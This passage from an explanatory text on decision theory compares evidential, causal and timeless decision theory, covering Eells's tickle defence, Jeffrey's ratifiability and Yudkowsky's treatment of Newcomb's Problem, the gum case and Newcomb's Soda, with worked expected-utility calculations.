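Some people will dislike this result, since many favour EDT mainly because agents who take only one box get the million dollars. Yudkowsky would like a version of the defence that let an evidential agent chew the gum and still take only one box. He notes that she could use the defence in one problem and not in the other, but she would need a reason for treating them differently. When Ellery Eells developed the defence in the early 1980s, most decision theorists thought two-boxing was rational, so the fact that it led to two-boxing in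 Newcomb's Problem counted in its favour.

### How complete the screening off must be

The proof assumes that the weights become exactly equal, and in Newcomb's Problem they have to be very close for the agent to take both boxes. Let a be the probability that the opaque box is full if she takes one box, and b the probability that it is full if she takes both, given everything she has noticed about herself. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000a and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000b + 1,000, so she takes one box whenever a − b is greater than 0.001.

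With a predictor who is 99% accurate, the difference starts at 0.98. If the agent's self-knowledge removed 99% of it, 0.0098 would remain. She would still take one box, because that is almost ten times the largest difference at which she would take both.

The agent needs less self-knowledge in the gum case than in Newcomb's problem. If the probability of the gene is p for an abstainer and p + d for a chewer, chewing carries the lower risk as long as 0.81d is less than 0.03 + 0.07p. She will chew if the remaining difference is 3.7 percentage points, whatever the value of p, and if p is one half she will chew with a difference of up to about 8 points. The margin is larger because the benefit of the gum is fairly large compared with the harm of the gene, while $1,000 is only a thousandth of what may be in the opaque box. An agent with moderately good self-knowledge could therefore follow EDT,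 chew the gum and take one box.

### Eells and the metatickle

People don't always feel an urge that reveals the hidden state. Eells argued that a rational agent can always learn what her own beliefs and desires are, and that this information, called a "metatickle", serves the same purpose. As Huttegger presents the argument, something in the agent's mind must allow the predictor to forecast her choice, and this is a common cause of the choice and the forecast. Eells assumed that such a cause can make a rational person do something only by giving her beliefs and desires that make it seem the best thing to do, and that she believes the cause works only in this way.

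*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) derives screening off from these assumptions in a few lines. Let C be the common cause, such as the gene, and let T now be a complete description of the agent's beliefs and desires.

1. The cause influences her act only through T, so once T is known, the act is equally likely with or without the cause: P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).
2. Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so her act is no evidence about the cause either: P(C | A & T) = P(C | T).
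3. The state and the act are correlated only because of the cause, so P(S | A & T) = P(S | T).

The first step has a gap, because the gene might affect how the agent reasons as well as what she wants. For example, it might make carriers worse at applying their own decision rule. Eells thought the agent would regard this influence as negligible compared with her training and the rest of her make-up. That is plausible for a gene that makes people like gum, but less plausible for a predictor who has studied how she thinks.

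Eells also needed to explain how an agent who is bad at introspection would come to know T. His answer was that she can learn it by watching herself deliberate. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, describes the process:

1. The agent calculates her expected utilities and leans towards an option.
2. She treats this leaning as evidence about herself and revises her probabilities.
3. She calculates again with the new probabilities, and her leaning may change.
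4. She repeats this until neither her probabilities nor her leaning changes any more. She has then reached a fixed point.

In the gum case, suppose the agent can't tell whether she has an urge, and that a leaning is as good a sign of the gene as the act would be. She first calculates a 74.4% risk if she chews gum and 26.8% if she abstains, so she leans towards abstaining. Noticing this leaning lowers her probability of having the gene to 18%, and actually chewing would no longer raise it. She calculates again and finds a 22.6% risk with gum and 26.8% without, so she now leans towards chewing. Noticing that leaning raises her probability of having the gene to 82%. A third calculation gives risks of 74.4% with gum and 83.2% without, so she still prefers to chew, and calculating again would not change her preference.

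An agent in Newcomb's Problem can go through the same steps. She first leans towards taking only the opaque box, which makes her nearly sure that it contains the million. Then she sees that she could also have the $1,000 in the other box, and leans towards taking both. This new leaning is evidence that the opaque box is empty, but, as under CDT, that gives her no reason to change her mind again.

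Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter soon objected to the original defence in *Where the Tickle defence goes wrong* (1983). Jackson discussed the metatickle version in a postscript to the 1985 reprint, and Eells replied the same year.

### Jeffrey's ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* contains the standard version of EDT, had a related idea. Skyrms explains in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that cases like Newcomb's Problem convinced Jeffrey that EDT's expected utilities are not always a good guide to choice. He wanted to deal with these cases without adding causal concepts to his theory.

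Jeffrey distinguished an agent's final decision from the act that carries it out. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best supposing the agent has decided on it. Schwarz's test for CDT uses the same criterion, but Jeffrey applied it with EDT's conditional probabilities. He summed up his rule as "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, and that once the agent has made her decision, her act gives no further evidence about the prediction. Only two-boxing is then ratifiable:

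| | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing she decides on one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Supposing she decides on both | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Jeffrey's proposal describes at a single moment the reasoning that Eells's agent goes through in stages. Sobel calls Eells's proposal a defence of evidential decision theory, but he calls Jeffrey's a revision of it, because Jeffrey replaced the rule of maximising expected utility with one of making ratifiable decisions.

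The philosopher Bas van Fraassen found a case that made Jeffrey doubt the new rule. Two prisoners must each confess or keep quiet. Confessing is dominant, because a prisoner who confesses serves four years instead of ten if the other confesses, and goes free instead of serving one year if the other keeps quiet. Each prisoner regards his own choice as strong evidence of the other's. If his act gives him no further evidence about the other's choice once he has decided, confessing is the only ratifiable option. But van Fraassen supposed that anything that would stop one prisoner from carrying out his decision would probably affect the other in the same way. A prisoner who has decided to confess will think that if he somehow kept quiet, the other would have kept quiet too, and he would serve one year instead of four, so keeping quiet becomes the ratifiable option. Jeffrey still thought that the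 prisoners should confess, and by 1983 he no longer regarded ratifiability as a full solution.

Sobel thinks this variant is far-fetched. Only an accident, such as a stroke or a secret dose of a truth drug, can stop a prisoner from acting on his final decision, and it is hard to see why the same accident should happen to both men.

In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1988) takes the case more seriously and uses it against Eells. An accidental slip doesn't result from the agent's beliefs and desires, so even full knowledge of them can't screen it off. Eells and Elliott Sober had replied that an agent should regard the direction of any slip as random. They said that if she thinks the slips are correlated with the state, her situation is to that extent unsuitable for a theory of rational choice. Armendt answers that deliberation is pointless only if she would end up doing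 the same thing whatever she decided. As long as her decision makes some difference to what she does, she still needs good advice, and EDT can give her bad advice.

Even extremely rare slips can cause trouble, because EDT evaluates each option using only the cases in which the agent takes it. Suppose an agent decides to take both boxes, so the opaque box has a 1% chance of being full if she carries out her decision. If she slips and takes only one box, there is a 1% chance that the predictor foresaw the slip and filled the box, and otherwise the chance that it is full stays at 1%. Given a slip, the box is therefore about 2% likely to be full. One-boxing is then worth about $19,900 to her and two-boxing $11,000, so two-boxing is no longer ratifiable.

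### Whether agents know themselves well enough

David Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also apply to people who are only partly rational. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are. Eells himself wrote that a decision theory should preferably be usable by less sophisticated agents.

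Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too. An agent who follows it must identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which can also be too much for a real person. He thinks philosophers should decide which theory is the better guide by comparing the best version of each. He adds, following Robert Stalnaker, that self-knowledge may be less demanding than it sounds, because if people can have unconscious beliefs, they can also have unconscious beliefs about those beliefs.

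This is a fair reply if the question is whether the two theories agree for ideal agents, but it doesn't help an ordinary person deciding whether to chew gum. To follow CDT, she only has to know that gum lowers the risk for carriers and non-carriers alike. If she follows EDT instead and has no idea what she wants, she compares a 74.4% risk with gum to a 26.8% risk without it, and doesn't chew.

### Whether deliberation reaches two-boxing

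Yudkowsky points out that Eells's process of repeated revision might never end. Brian Skyrms found the more specific problem that it can end with the wrong result. The agents described above learned everything about themselves from a single tentative decision, whereas Skyrms's agent changes her mind gradually.

Let t be her probability that she will take both boxes. Skyrms assumed that t rises whenever two-boxing has the higher expected utility and falls whenever one-boxing does. He also assumed that a − b shrinks to zero as she becomes certain that she will one-box or certain that she will two-box.

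Suppose, for example, that the difference is 3.92 × t × (1 − t), which is 0.98 when she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two. One-boxing then looks far better, so t falls. When t reaches about 0.00026, the difference is 0.001 and the two options tie. If t fell any further, two-boxing would look better and t would rise again. So she stays there, almost sure that she will take one box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". With these figures, she will end up certain of two-boxing only if she is more than 99.97% sure of it at the start.

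Eells responded with a model in which agents also feel some urgency to decide, and so avoid indecision. Huttegger objects that this urgency is not among the preferences that EDT represents. In his view, Eells had moved to a new theory instead of reconciling EDT with CDT.

Huttegger prefers to change Skyrms's assumption about self-knowledge. An agent can know her own mind thoroughly and still be undecided, so there is no reason to make the shrinking of a − b depend on how certain she is of what she will do. In his model, a and b move closer together as she deliberates. Suppose each round of reflection halves the difference. After nine rounds it has fallen from 0.98 to 0.0019, and she is still moving towards one-boxing. After the tenth it is below 0.001, so from then on she moves towards certainty that she will take both boxes.

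She also passes through the point where the options tie, but she doesn't stop there. Huttegger sees no reason for her to stop, because she may have more to learn about herself as long as her act is correlated with the state. Even a little more self-knowledge at that point would make two-boxing look better.

He shows that an agent in Newcomb's Problem will reach two-boxing under many assumptions about the speed and path of her deliberation. But in every case he assumes that the correlation keeps shrinking until it has almost gone. Eells's critics doubt this, and Huttegger agrees that it isn't always true.

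### Problems without a dominant option

The proof only covers problems with a dominant option. In other problems, an agent who follows EDT may choose differently from a causal agent, even when screening off is complete. Sobel accepts, for the sake of argument, Eells's claim that deliberation removes every misleading correlation, but describes a case in which deliberation still leads the agent to the wrong choice.

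A man at the cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the word "POPCORN" flashes on the screen, too fast for him to notice, exactly when there is popcorn. He is very suggestible, so he thinks he will go to the lobby only if the signal makes him. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn. Neither option is dominant, since he would rather go if there is popcorn and stay if there isn't.

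Suppose that going is worth 10 to him if there is popcorn and −10 if there isn't, while staying is worth −5 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't. He gives popcorn a probability of 1%, so a causal agent in his position would value going at −9.8 and staying at about 0. But if popcorn is 90% likely given that he goes, then going is worth 8 under EDT. He leans towards going, takes this as a sign that there is popcorn, and leans further. By the end he is nearly sure that there is popcorn whether or not he goes, and his act no longer provides any evidence. Even a causal calculation with his new probabilities would favour going. Sobel objects that the agent started out nearly certain that there was no popcorn and should have stayed in his seat.

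Khan finds a similar limit in Huttegger's model by applying it to Death in Damascus, where Tereza can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. If survival adds 10 to her utility and fleeing subtracts 1, she prefers to stay whenever P(Death in Aleppo | stay) + P(Death in Aleppo | flee) is greater than 0.9. If Death is 99% likely to be in whichever city she chooses, these probabilities start at 0.01 and 0.99. If they then approach each other at equal speed, their sum stays at 1 until they meet at 0.5, so she ends up certain that she will stay. In James Joyce's version of CDT, she would end her deliberation with a 47.4% probability of fleeing. Khan shows that the path by which the two probabilities meet can change the result in this problem, while in Newcomb's Problem every path leads to two-boxing.

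### Predictors who know more than the agent

In Newcomb's Problem, the defence depends on whether an agent's self-knowledge can screen off her choice from an accurate prediction. If it does, the prediction can only be so accurate. Suppose that 90% of the agents who have noticed the same things about themselves take both boxes. If screening off holds, the predictor's forecasts within this group are unrelated to what each agent chooses, so he can do no better than to forecast two-boxing for everyone and be right 90% of the time. If he is right about 99% of them, he must know something that they don't. His forecasts then partly track which of them will take one box, so screening off fails.

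Suppose he is 99% accurate about both the one-boxers and the two-boxers in this group. An agent who follows EDT and has noticed that she is inclined to two-box will still calculate an expected $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so she will still take one.

A defender of Eells can reply that an agent who has finished deliberating is practically certain of what she will do. If more than 99% of the agents in her position go on to take both boxes, a predictor can be 99% accurate about them without knowing anything that they don't. Screening off is then possible but not guaranteed, because it also depends on whether the predictor can foresee which few agents will depart from their decision. The usual descriptions of Newcomb's Problem don't specify this. He will miss last-minute changes of mind if he only detected yesterday's inclinations, but he may foresee many of them if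 he worked through each agent's whole deliberation.

Huttegger accepts that screening off can fail when an agent believes that the predictor understands her decisions better than she does. He says an agent acts with "integrity" if her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she endorses. An agent whose self-knowledge fails to screen off her act must think that something else is influencing her, so she sees herself partly as an outside observer would. Huttegger finds her position peculiar, though he sees nothing irrational in her belief about the predictor. He regards cases of integrity as the most natural setting for decision theory, and he claims only that EDT and CDT agree when self-knowledge comes close enough to screening off the act.

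That restriction excludes some of the agents whom the debate is about. Someone who has watched the predictor succeed a thousand times may reasonably suspect that he knows her better than she knows herself. If she follows CDT, she takes both boxes regardless. If she follows EDT, the defence guarantees that she will take the dominant option only if her self-knowledge screens off her act from the contents of the box. She takes one box if, given what she knows about herself, the probability that the box is full is still more than 0.001 higher conditional on taking one box than on taking both.

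## How timeless decision theory can reject a dominant option

An agent who follows TDT agrees with the causal decision theorist about the physical facts, including that nothing she does now can alter the contents of the opaque box and that chewing gum can't alter her genes. They differ in what they suppose when they compare options. The causal decision theorist supposes that his hand reaches for one box or for two, and that everything before that moment stays as it was. The TDT agent supposes that the calculation by which she decides has one result or another. If the same calculation also takes place somewhere else, such as in a predictor's model of her, she supposes that it has the same result there.

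### The two calculators

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Both are about to multiply 678 by 987 and display the answer at the same moment, so no signal can pass between them in time. An observer has inspected both machines transistor by transistor but hasn't worked out the answer. A reliable source has told her that the product is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she considers them equally likely.

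She would pay $1 for a bet that pays $10 if the Mongolian display shows 669,186, and the same for one that pays $10 if the Neptune display shows 669,168. But she wouldn't pay even ten cents for a bet that pays $100 if both happen, because two working calculators can't show different answers to the same multiplication. If she treated the displays as independent, she would give that combination a 25% chance and value that bet at $25.

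In an ordinary causal diagram, two events that don't affect each other are correlated only if they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears for anyone who knows enough about that cause. In Yudkowsky's example, someone rolls a die and sends the result in sealed envelopes to Mongolia and Neptune, where two assistants each roll another die and add the two numbers. The totals are correlated, but an observer who knows the number in the envelopes learns nothing more about one total by seeing the other. With the calculators, however, the observer already knows every relevant physical fact about how they started out, and she could still learn what one display shows by looking at the other, because the only thing she doesn't know is the answer to the calculation.

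Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the diagram for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. The displays keep their own nodes because a machine can malfunction. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) gives the example of a calculator with a faulty carrying mechanism. Yudkowsky's 2009 blog post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes three calculators that are all given a different problem. If two show 56,088 and the third shows 56,086, an observer will treat all three displays as evidence about the correct answer.

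Yudkowsky holds that uncertainty about an unfinished calculation behaves like uncertainty about a cause, so a diagram that leaves it out will lead to bad bets. He does not claim that the new node stands for a strange kind of object that moves the displays.

### Andy and his copy

He next adds a second element to the diagram, the agent's own decision, which he treats as the output of a calculation like the one the calculators perform. He illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's Problem in which the predictor's method is known.

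Andy's mind runs on a computer, so experimenters can copy it exactly. When he arrives at 7 a.m., they copy him and his surroundings and run the copy through the whole experiment. The copy hears a recording saying that the opaque box is already full or already empty, and then chooses. The experimenters put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the copy takes one box. At 8 a.m. the real Andy hears the same recording and chooses.

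In the diagram, arrows run from Andy's state at 7 a.m. to the copy's choice and to his own choice at 8 a.m. Another arrow runs from the copy's choice to the contents of the box. The new node, which represents the output of Andy's decision computation, has arrows to both choices. No arrow runs from Andy's choice to the contents of the box, so a causal decision theorist who cuts the arrows into Andy's choice will find that the contents stay the same whatever Andy does.

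Under TDT, Andy makes the cut one step further back:

1. He draws a causal diagram of the problem.
2. He adds a node for the output of his decision computation, with arrows to his own act and to everything else that carries out or predicts that computation.
3. He sets this node to one of his options, cuts any arrows that lead into it, and works out how likely each state would then be.
4. He calculates the option's expected utility with those probabilities. He does the same for every other option and takes the best.

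If the output is "one box", the copy takes one box, the experimenters fill the opaque box, and Andy collects $1,000,000. If the output is "both boxes", the copy takes both, the experimenters leave the opaque box empty, and Andy collects $1,000. So he takes only the opaque box.

The formula resembles the one for CDT:

**TDT:** EU(A) = Σ P(D = A □→ S) × U(A & S)

Here D is the output of the agent's decision computation, and P(D = A □→ S) is the probability that S would hold if that output were A. Altair describes TDT as an addendum to CDT because the agent still asks what would follow from an intervention, but intervenes on the output of a computation instead of on a physical act.

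Yudkowsky argues for the change by describing Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games. When Bob sees a player take only the opaque box, he correctly expects it to hold a million dollars. But on his own turn, he treats his choice as if it had no causes and concludes that it has nothing to do with the contents. He has replaced the diagram he used to predict a thousand games with one in which he is a special case. In Andy's version of the problem, this would mean imagining that the same computation has one output in the copy and another in Andy, as if 678 × 987 were 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune. With the new node, Andy and an onlooker can use the same diagram. If either of them thinks Andy is 60% likely to take one box, he should also think the box is 60% likely to be full.

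A causal decision theorist may reply that Andy also imagines something impossible, because he considers two outputs of a fixed computation that can have only one. Yudkowsky accepts this, but says Andy does not yet know which output is impossible.

### Where the proof of dominance fails

The proof for CDT depended on each state having the same weight under every option. Under TDT the weights can differ, because a state may depend on the output of the agent's computation even though it doesn't depend on her physical act.

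Suppose option A strictly dominates option B. Let P(S if A) be the probability of state S on the supposition that the output is A, and P(S if B) its probability on the supposition that the output is B. The difference between the two expected utilities is then the sum of two terms:

EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ P(S if A) × [U(A & S) − U(B & S)] + Σ [P(S if A) − P(S if B)] × U(B & S)

The first term is what A gains over B within each state, and it is positive because A dominates B. The second is what A gains or loses because the states have different probabilities under A than under B. Under CDT the second term is zero when the agent knows that she can't affect the states, so CDT prefers A. Under TDT it can be negative enough to outweigh the first term, and then TDT prefers B.

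With only two states, there is a simple threshold. Suppose the good state is better than the bad one by G for both options, and the dominant option is better than the dominated one by g in both states. Let V be the value of taking the dominated option in the bad state. Let a be the probability of the good state if the output is the dominated option, and b its probability if the output is the dominant one.

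- dominated option: V + aG
- dominant option: V + bG + g

The dominated option therefore has the higher expected utility when (a − b)G > g, that is, when **a − b > g/G**. An agent who follows TDT rejects the dominant option when the output of her computation shifts the probability of the good state by more than the ratio of the small benefit to the large one.

A version of this inequality also applies to EDT. Altair derives it for a case about *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that lives mainly in cats. Suppose that infection makes people fonder of cats and harms some of those infected. If adoring cats would add s to an agent's utility and the harm would subtract B, then under EDT she should adore cats only if s/B is greater than the probability of harm given that she adores cats minus its probability given that she doesn't. TDT has the same threshold, s/B, but an agent following EDT compares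 it with the whole correlation between her act and the state, while one following TDT uses only the part that would change if her computation had a different output.

Timeless decision theory doesn't always reject the dominant option. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, Altair finds that defecting no longer dominates if the other player's decision depends on the output of the agent's own computation. If it doesn't, "dominance is restored".

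### A fallible predictor

In Newcomb's Problem, G is $1,000,000 and g is $1,000, so the threshold is 0.001. With an exact copy, as in Andy's case, a is 1 and b is 0, so the difference between them is 1, a thousand times the threshold.

A predictor doesn't have to copy anyone exactly. Yudkowsky imagines one who simulates Andy in rooms with walls of many colours, but never in the green room where the real Andy sits. If 999 out of 1,000 simulated Andys take one box, the predictor can be very confident that the real one will too, because the colour of the walls has little to do with anyone's reasons for choosing. The predictor may not need to run a simulation at all, since a quick calculation can give the same result as a slow one. When the young Gauss's teacher told him to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, he answered 5,050 without adding them one by one.

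If the predictor is usually right, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the output of Andy's computation to the prediction and assigns a probability that the two will match. He points the arrow this way because changing how Andy decides would change the prediction, but not vice versa. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc", since causal diagrams are not obviously suited to showing how one piece of reasoning depends on another.

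Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about one-boxers and about two-boxers. The opaque box is then 90% likely to be full if the output is "one box" and 10% likely to be full if it is "both boxes":

- one-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

In the two-term formula, two-boxing gains $1,000 within each state but loses $800,000 because a full box is less likely, so it is $799,000 worse than one-boxing.

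More generally, if the predictor's accuracy is r for both kinds of player, a − b is r − (1 − r), or 2r − 1. This is greater than 0.001 when r is greater than 50.05%. EDT gives the same figures, because here the output of the agent's computation accounts for the whole correlation between the choice and the contents of the box.

The threshold also shows when an agent who follows TDT will take both boxes. If the transparent box held $900,000 instead of $1,000, the threshold would be 0.9, and a predictor would have to be more than 95% accurate to make one-boxing the better option. At 90% accuracy, one-boxing would be worth $900,000 and two-boxing $1,000,000.

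A good record of predictions is not enough to justify taking one box either. Yudkowsky notes in passing that if every previous player had taken one box and found it full, the predictor might be filling the box every time without predicting anything. Then a and b would both be 1, and the agent should take both boxes to get the extra $1,000.

She may also be unsure whether the predictor's method has anything to do with her reasoning. Suppose there is a probability c that he works out her decision correctly, and that otherwise he chooses whether to fill the box without regard to her decision. Then a − b equals c. With the standard amounts, she should take one box if c is greater than one in a thousand.

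### The gum case

In the gum case, Yudkowsky has to explain how chewing could remain a sign of the gene CGTA. If everyone reasoned causally, they would all start chewing after reading the second study, and chewing would no longer indicate who has the gene. So he imagines a world where most people lack the gene and are instinctive evidential reasoners who have never heard of the tickle defence. These people avoid gum. The gene makes its carriers reason differently, and they chew. Louie is a carrier, although he may not know it.

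The diagram has a node for each way of reasoning. Computation E is evidential reasoning, and its output is "avoid gum". Computation X is the reasoning of people who carry the gene CGTA, and its output is "chew". Both have arrows to Louie's decision, and CGTA determines which one his decision depends on, E if he lacks the gene and X if he has it. The gene also has an arrow to throat abscesses. Neither computation has an arrow to the gene, because the output of a computation has no influence on who was born with CGTA.

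An agent in Louie's position who follows TDT therefore gives the gene the same probability whether she supposes that the output of X is "chew" or "avoid gum". Using the death rates from the original story, Louie's risk is:

| | X's output is "chew" | X's output is "avoid gum" |
|---|---|---|
| Louie knows he has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Louie thinks it 50% likely that he has the gene | 50% | 55% |

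The figures in the second row are averages. If Louie lacks the gene, he carries out E, avoids gum and has an 11% risk, whatever X outputs. If he has the gene, his risk is 89% if X outputs chewing and 99% if it outputs avoiding gum. Chewing is the better output in both rows.

The agent would still choose the dominant option, chewing, if the gene only gave people a taste for gum and carriers and non-carriers decided in the same way. In that case there is a single decision computation, and its output still has no arrow to the gene, so the weights are fixed and the second term of the formula is zero. At a 50% probability of carrying CGTA, her risk is 48.5% if she chews and 55% if she doesn't, the same as under CDT.

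Louie can accept that his decision to chew is bad news, since once he has made it he should conclude, as any onlooker would, that he probably has the gene. But he rejects the evidential reasoner's thought that if he avoided gum, he would probably not have the gene. Yudkowsky points out that this thought changes Louie's decision but not those of the other carriers, although they all carry out the same computation. If that computation's output were "avoid gum", every carrier would avoid it. Nobody in the population would chew, and avoiding gum would no longer be a sign of good genes.

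The table gives the probabilities that each theory assigns in the two problems, which place TDT between the others. It assumes that the predictor is 90% accurate, that the proportions of carriers among chewers and abstainers are the same as before, and that the agent initially assigns a probability of 50% to the box being full and 50% to her having the gene.

| | Box full, if she takes one / both | Gene present, if she chews / abstains |
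|---|---|---|
| EDT without the tickle defence | 90% / 10% | 90% / 10% |
| EDT with complete screening off | the same for both | the same for both |
| CDT | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| TDT | 90% / 10% | 50% / 50% |

### An answer to Nozick

Nozick asked one-boxers to name a difference between the two problems that would justify following the dominance principle in one but not the other. One such difference, shown in the diagrams, is that the prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision computation, while the gene does not.

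Before introducing any diagrams, Yudkowsky gives a simpler argument, in terms a causal decision theorist can accept, that the problems differ in structure. Suppose the agent can make an unbreakable resolution before the predictor examines her. If she follows CDT, she will resolve to take only the opaque box, because her resolution will cause the predictor to foresee one-boxing and fill the box. At 90% accuracy, this raises her expected payoff from $101,000 to $900,000. But if she knows she will soon face the gum decision, she has no reason to resolve to avoid gum, because she was born with her genes and the resolution would only deprive her of gum's protection.

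This shows that Gibbard and Harper were too quick to say the two problems have the same structure, but it doesn't show that someone who never made the resolution should act as if she had. A two-boxer can say that the two call for different decisions because an early resolution has an effect that a late choice lacks. Yudkowsky concedes that the causal agent's preferences are not really reversed, since she would always rather have $1,001,000 than $1,000,000. A two-boxer can even accept the diagram with the extra node. Yudkowsky stresses that the diagram only describes what depends on what, and that using it doesn't commit anyone to choosing by TDT.

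Nozick later suggested a different explanation of why people take one box and still chew gum. In his 1993 book *The Nature of Rationality*, he proposed that they weigh evidential and causal expected utility together. With a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxing is ahead by $799,000 on the evidential calculation and behind by $1,000 on the causal one, so someone who gives the evidential calculation a weight of more than 0.125% will take one box. In the gum case, the evidential calculation favours abstaining by 61.1 percentage points and the causal one favours chewing by 6.5, so someone will chew if the evidential weight is below about 9.6%. A person whose evidential weight is between these two figures will both take one box and chew gum.

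But the combination then depends on the size of the stakes. Yudkowsky objects that people keep choosing this way in a case with the same stakes as Newcomb's Problem. The smoking lesion illustrates the difficulty when it is given Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, which are the same $1,000 and $1,000,000. If cancer is 90% likely given that the agent smokes and 10% likely given that she doesn't, the evidential calculation favours abstaining by $799,000 and the causal one favours smoking by $1,000. Every weight that leads her to take one box now also leads her to give up smoking. Under TDT she takes one box but still smokes, because the output of her computation has no influence on the lesion.

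TDT's answer to Nozick depends on how the predictor works, which Newcomb's Problem usually leaves open. A predictor might look only at players' ages and be 90% accurate because most young people take one box and most older people take both. Age would then play the same role as the gene in Louie's story. A different output wouldn't have made the agent younger, so she should take both boxes, even though the predictor's record is as good as before. Yudkowsky assumes a predictor who extrapolates each agent's decision, which justifies the arrow from the output to the prediction.

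### Why the tickle defence is not the same theory

TDT and the tickle defence are different theories, although both get an agent to chew the gum without requiring her to ignore evidence about herself. When the tickle defence succeeds, the agent takes a dominant option whenever there is one, whereas under TDT she sometimes refuses it, as in Newcomb's Problem.

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and the tickle defence share a step. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* says the agent should take into account everything she knows about the starting conditions of her decision computation, which screens off the factors that shaped it. The post compares this with a person's upbringing, which may determine who makes a decision while leaving the decision up to that person. In the earlier example of the town where carriers tend to feel an urge for gum, an agent who notices the urge should think it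 90% likely that she has the gene. Under TDT, she then calculates an 80.9% risk if she chews and a 90.2% risk if she doesn't, the same figures as under the tickle defence.

Even in this town, the two approaches differ for someone who has not checked whether she feels an urge. The tickle defence can't help her until she checks, but TDT doesn't require her to, because the output of her computation has no influence on the gene, however much she knows about herself.

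In Newcomb's Problem, timeless decision theory and the tickle defence disagree even if all the tickle defence's requirements are met. Suppose an agent knows her own mind so well that she is practically certain she will take one box. The predictor is 99% accurate, and carrying out her decision would give her no further evidence about what he predicted. The opaque box is then 99% likely to be full whatever she does. Using the tickle defence, she calculates an expected $990,000 for taking one box and $991,000 for taking both, so she decides to take both instead.

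Under TDT, she has the same evidence but doesn't hold the prediction fixed when she considers taking both boxes. Her inclination towards one box arose during her decision computation, so it isn't one of the computation's starting conditions. If the computation had ended in two-boxing, the predictor would very probably have foreseen that, including the last-minute change of mind. She therefore compares an expected $990,000 for taking one box with 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 for taking both.

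Once the observer has worked out that 678 × 987 is 669,186, she can learn nothing about the calculator display on Neptune from the one in Mongolia, because her knowledge of the answer screens one off from the other. But both displays still depend on the product, and if it had been 669,168, both would have shown 669,168. Similarly, an agent's self-knowledge can remove the evidence that an act would provide, as the tickle defence requires, without removing this kind of dependence.

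An evidential agent with moderate self-knowledge may make the same choices as an agent who follows TDT, but only because some correlation remains and the two problems have different stakes. If she knew herself better, she might take both boxes.

### The missing algorithm

Yudkowsky's manuscript describes this procedure in words and diagrams but never states it as a formal algorithm. Near the end, he postpones the formal presentation, saying that he wants to add significant steps related to Jeffrey's ratifiability and that an example would best show why they are needed. The remaining pages discuss free will and determinism.

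*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives a one-line formula for choosing an option. The agent calculates each option's expected utility on the assumption that "this computation yields" that option, and chooses the option with the highest. The formula refers to itself, since "this computation" is the one evaluating it. If the agent tried to predict her own output by running the computation again, she would have to run it again inside that run, and would never finish. She avoids this by assuming each output in turn instead of predicting it.

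The formula doesn't provide the diagram. The post describes gaps in how to draw one when computations depend on each other, are only loosely correlated, or reason about each other without simulating each other exactly. Altair likewise writes that deciding where to put the extra nodes, and what probabilities to attach to them, is "not yet an algorithmic process".

This hardly matters for Andy, because his copy carries out exactly the same computation, but it matters a great deal when a human predictor talks to someone for an hour and then guesses what she will do. Yudkowsky would be sceptical of a report that anyone could do this with 90% accuracy, but he doesn't rule it out. Such a predictor might be following her reasoning or relying on her age and accent. With $1,000 in one box and a possible $1,000,000 in the other, the agent should take only the opaque box if her computation's output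 shifts the probability that it is full by more than one in a thousand. The theory includes no procedure for estimating that shift.

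## Further cases where the theories agree or part

Someone who chews the gum and takes one box might be responding only to the different stakes of the two problems. Yudkowsky devised a case that rules this out.

### Newcomb's Soda

A volunteer in a double-blind trial drinks one of two sodas and then chooses between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. The Chocolate Soda produces a strong desire for chocolate, and the Vanilla Soda a strong desire for vanilla. Both desires are unconscious, so she can discover hers only by seeing which ice cream she picks. After the trial, everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda receives $1,000,000, and everyone who ate vanilla ice cream receives $1,000.

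| | Drank the Chocolate Soda | Drank the Vanilla Soda |
|---|---|---|
| Eat chocolate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Eat vanilla | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's Problem, and vanilla strictly dominates chocolate. The correlation is also the same as with a 90% accurate predictor. Among the earlier volunteers, 90% of those who ate chocolate had drunk the Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk the Vanilla Soda. But a pseudo-random algorithm, rather than a predictor, assigned the sodas, giving each to half of the volunteers.

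Without the tickle defence, an agent who follows EDT expects $900,000 from chocolate and $101,000 from vanilla, so she eats chocolate. Under CDT, the chance that she drank the Chocolate Soda is 50% whatever she eats, so she expects $500,000 from chocolate and $501,000 from vanilla. The figures are the same under TDT, because the output of her decision computation had no influence on the algorithm that assigned the sodas. She therefore eats vanilla under both CDT and TDT.

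As in the gum case, the correlation would disappear if everyone reasoned in either of these ways. But Yudkowsky assumes ordinary volunteers, and he finds the 90% figure believable because he thinks people are very good at rationalising what they already want.

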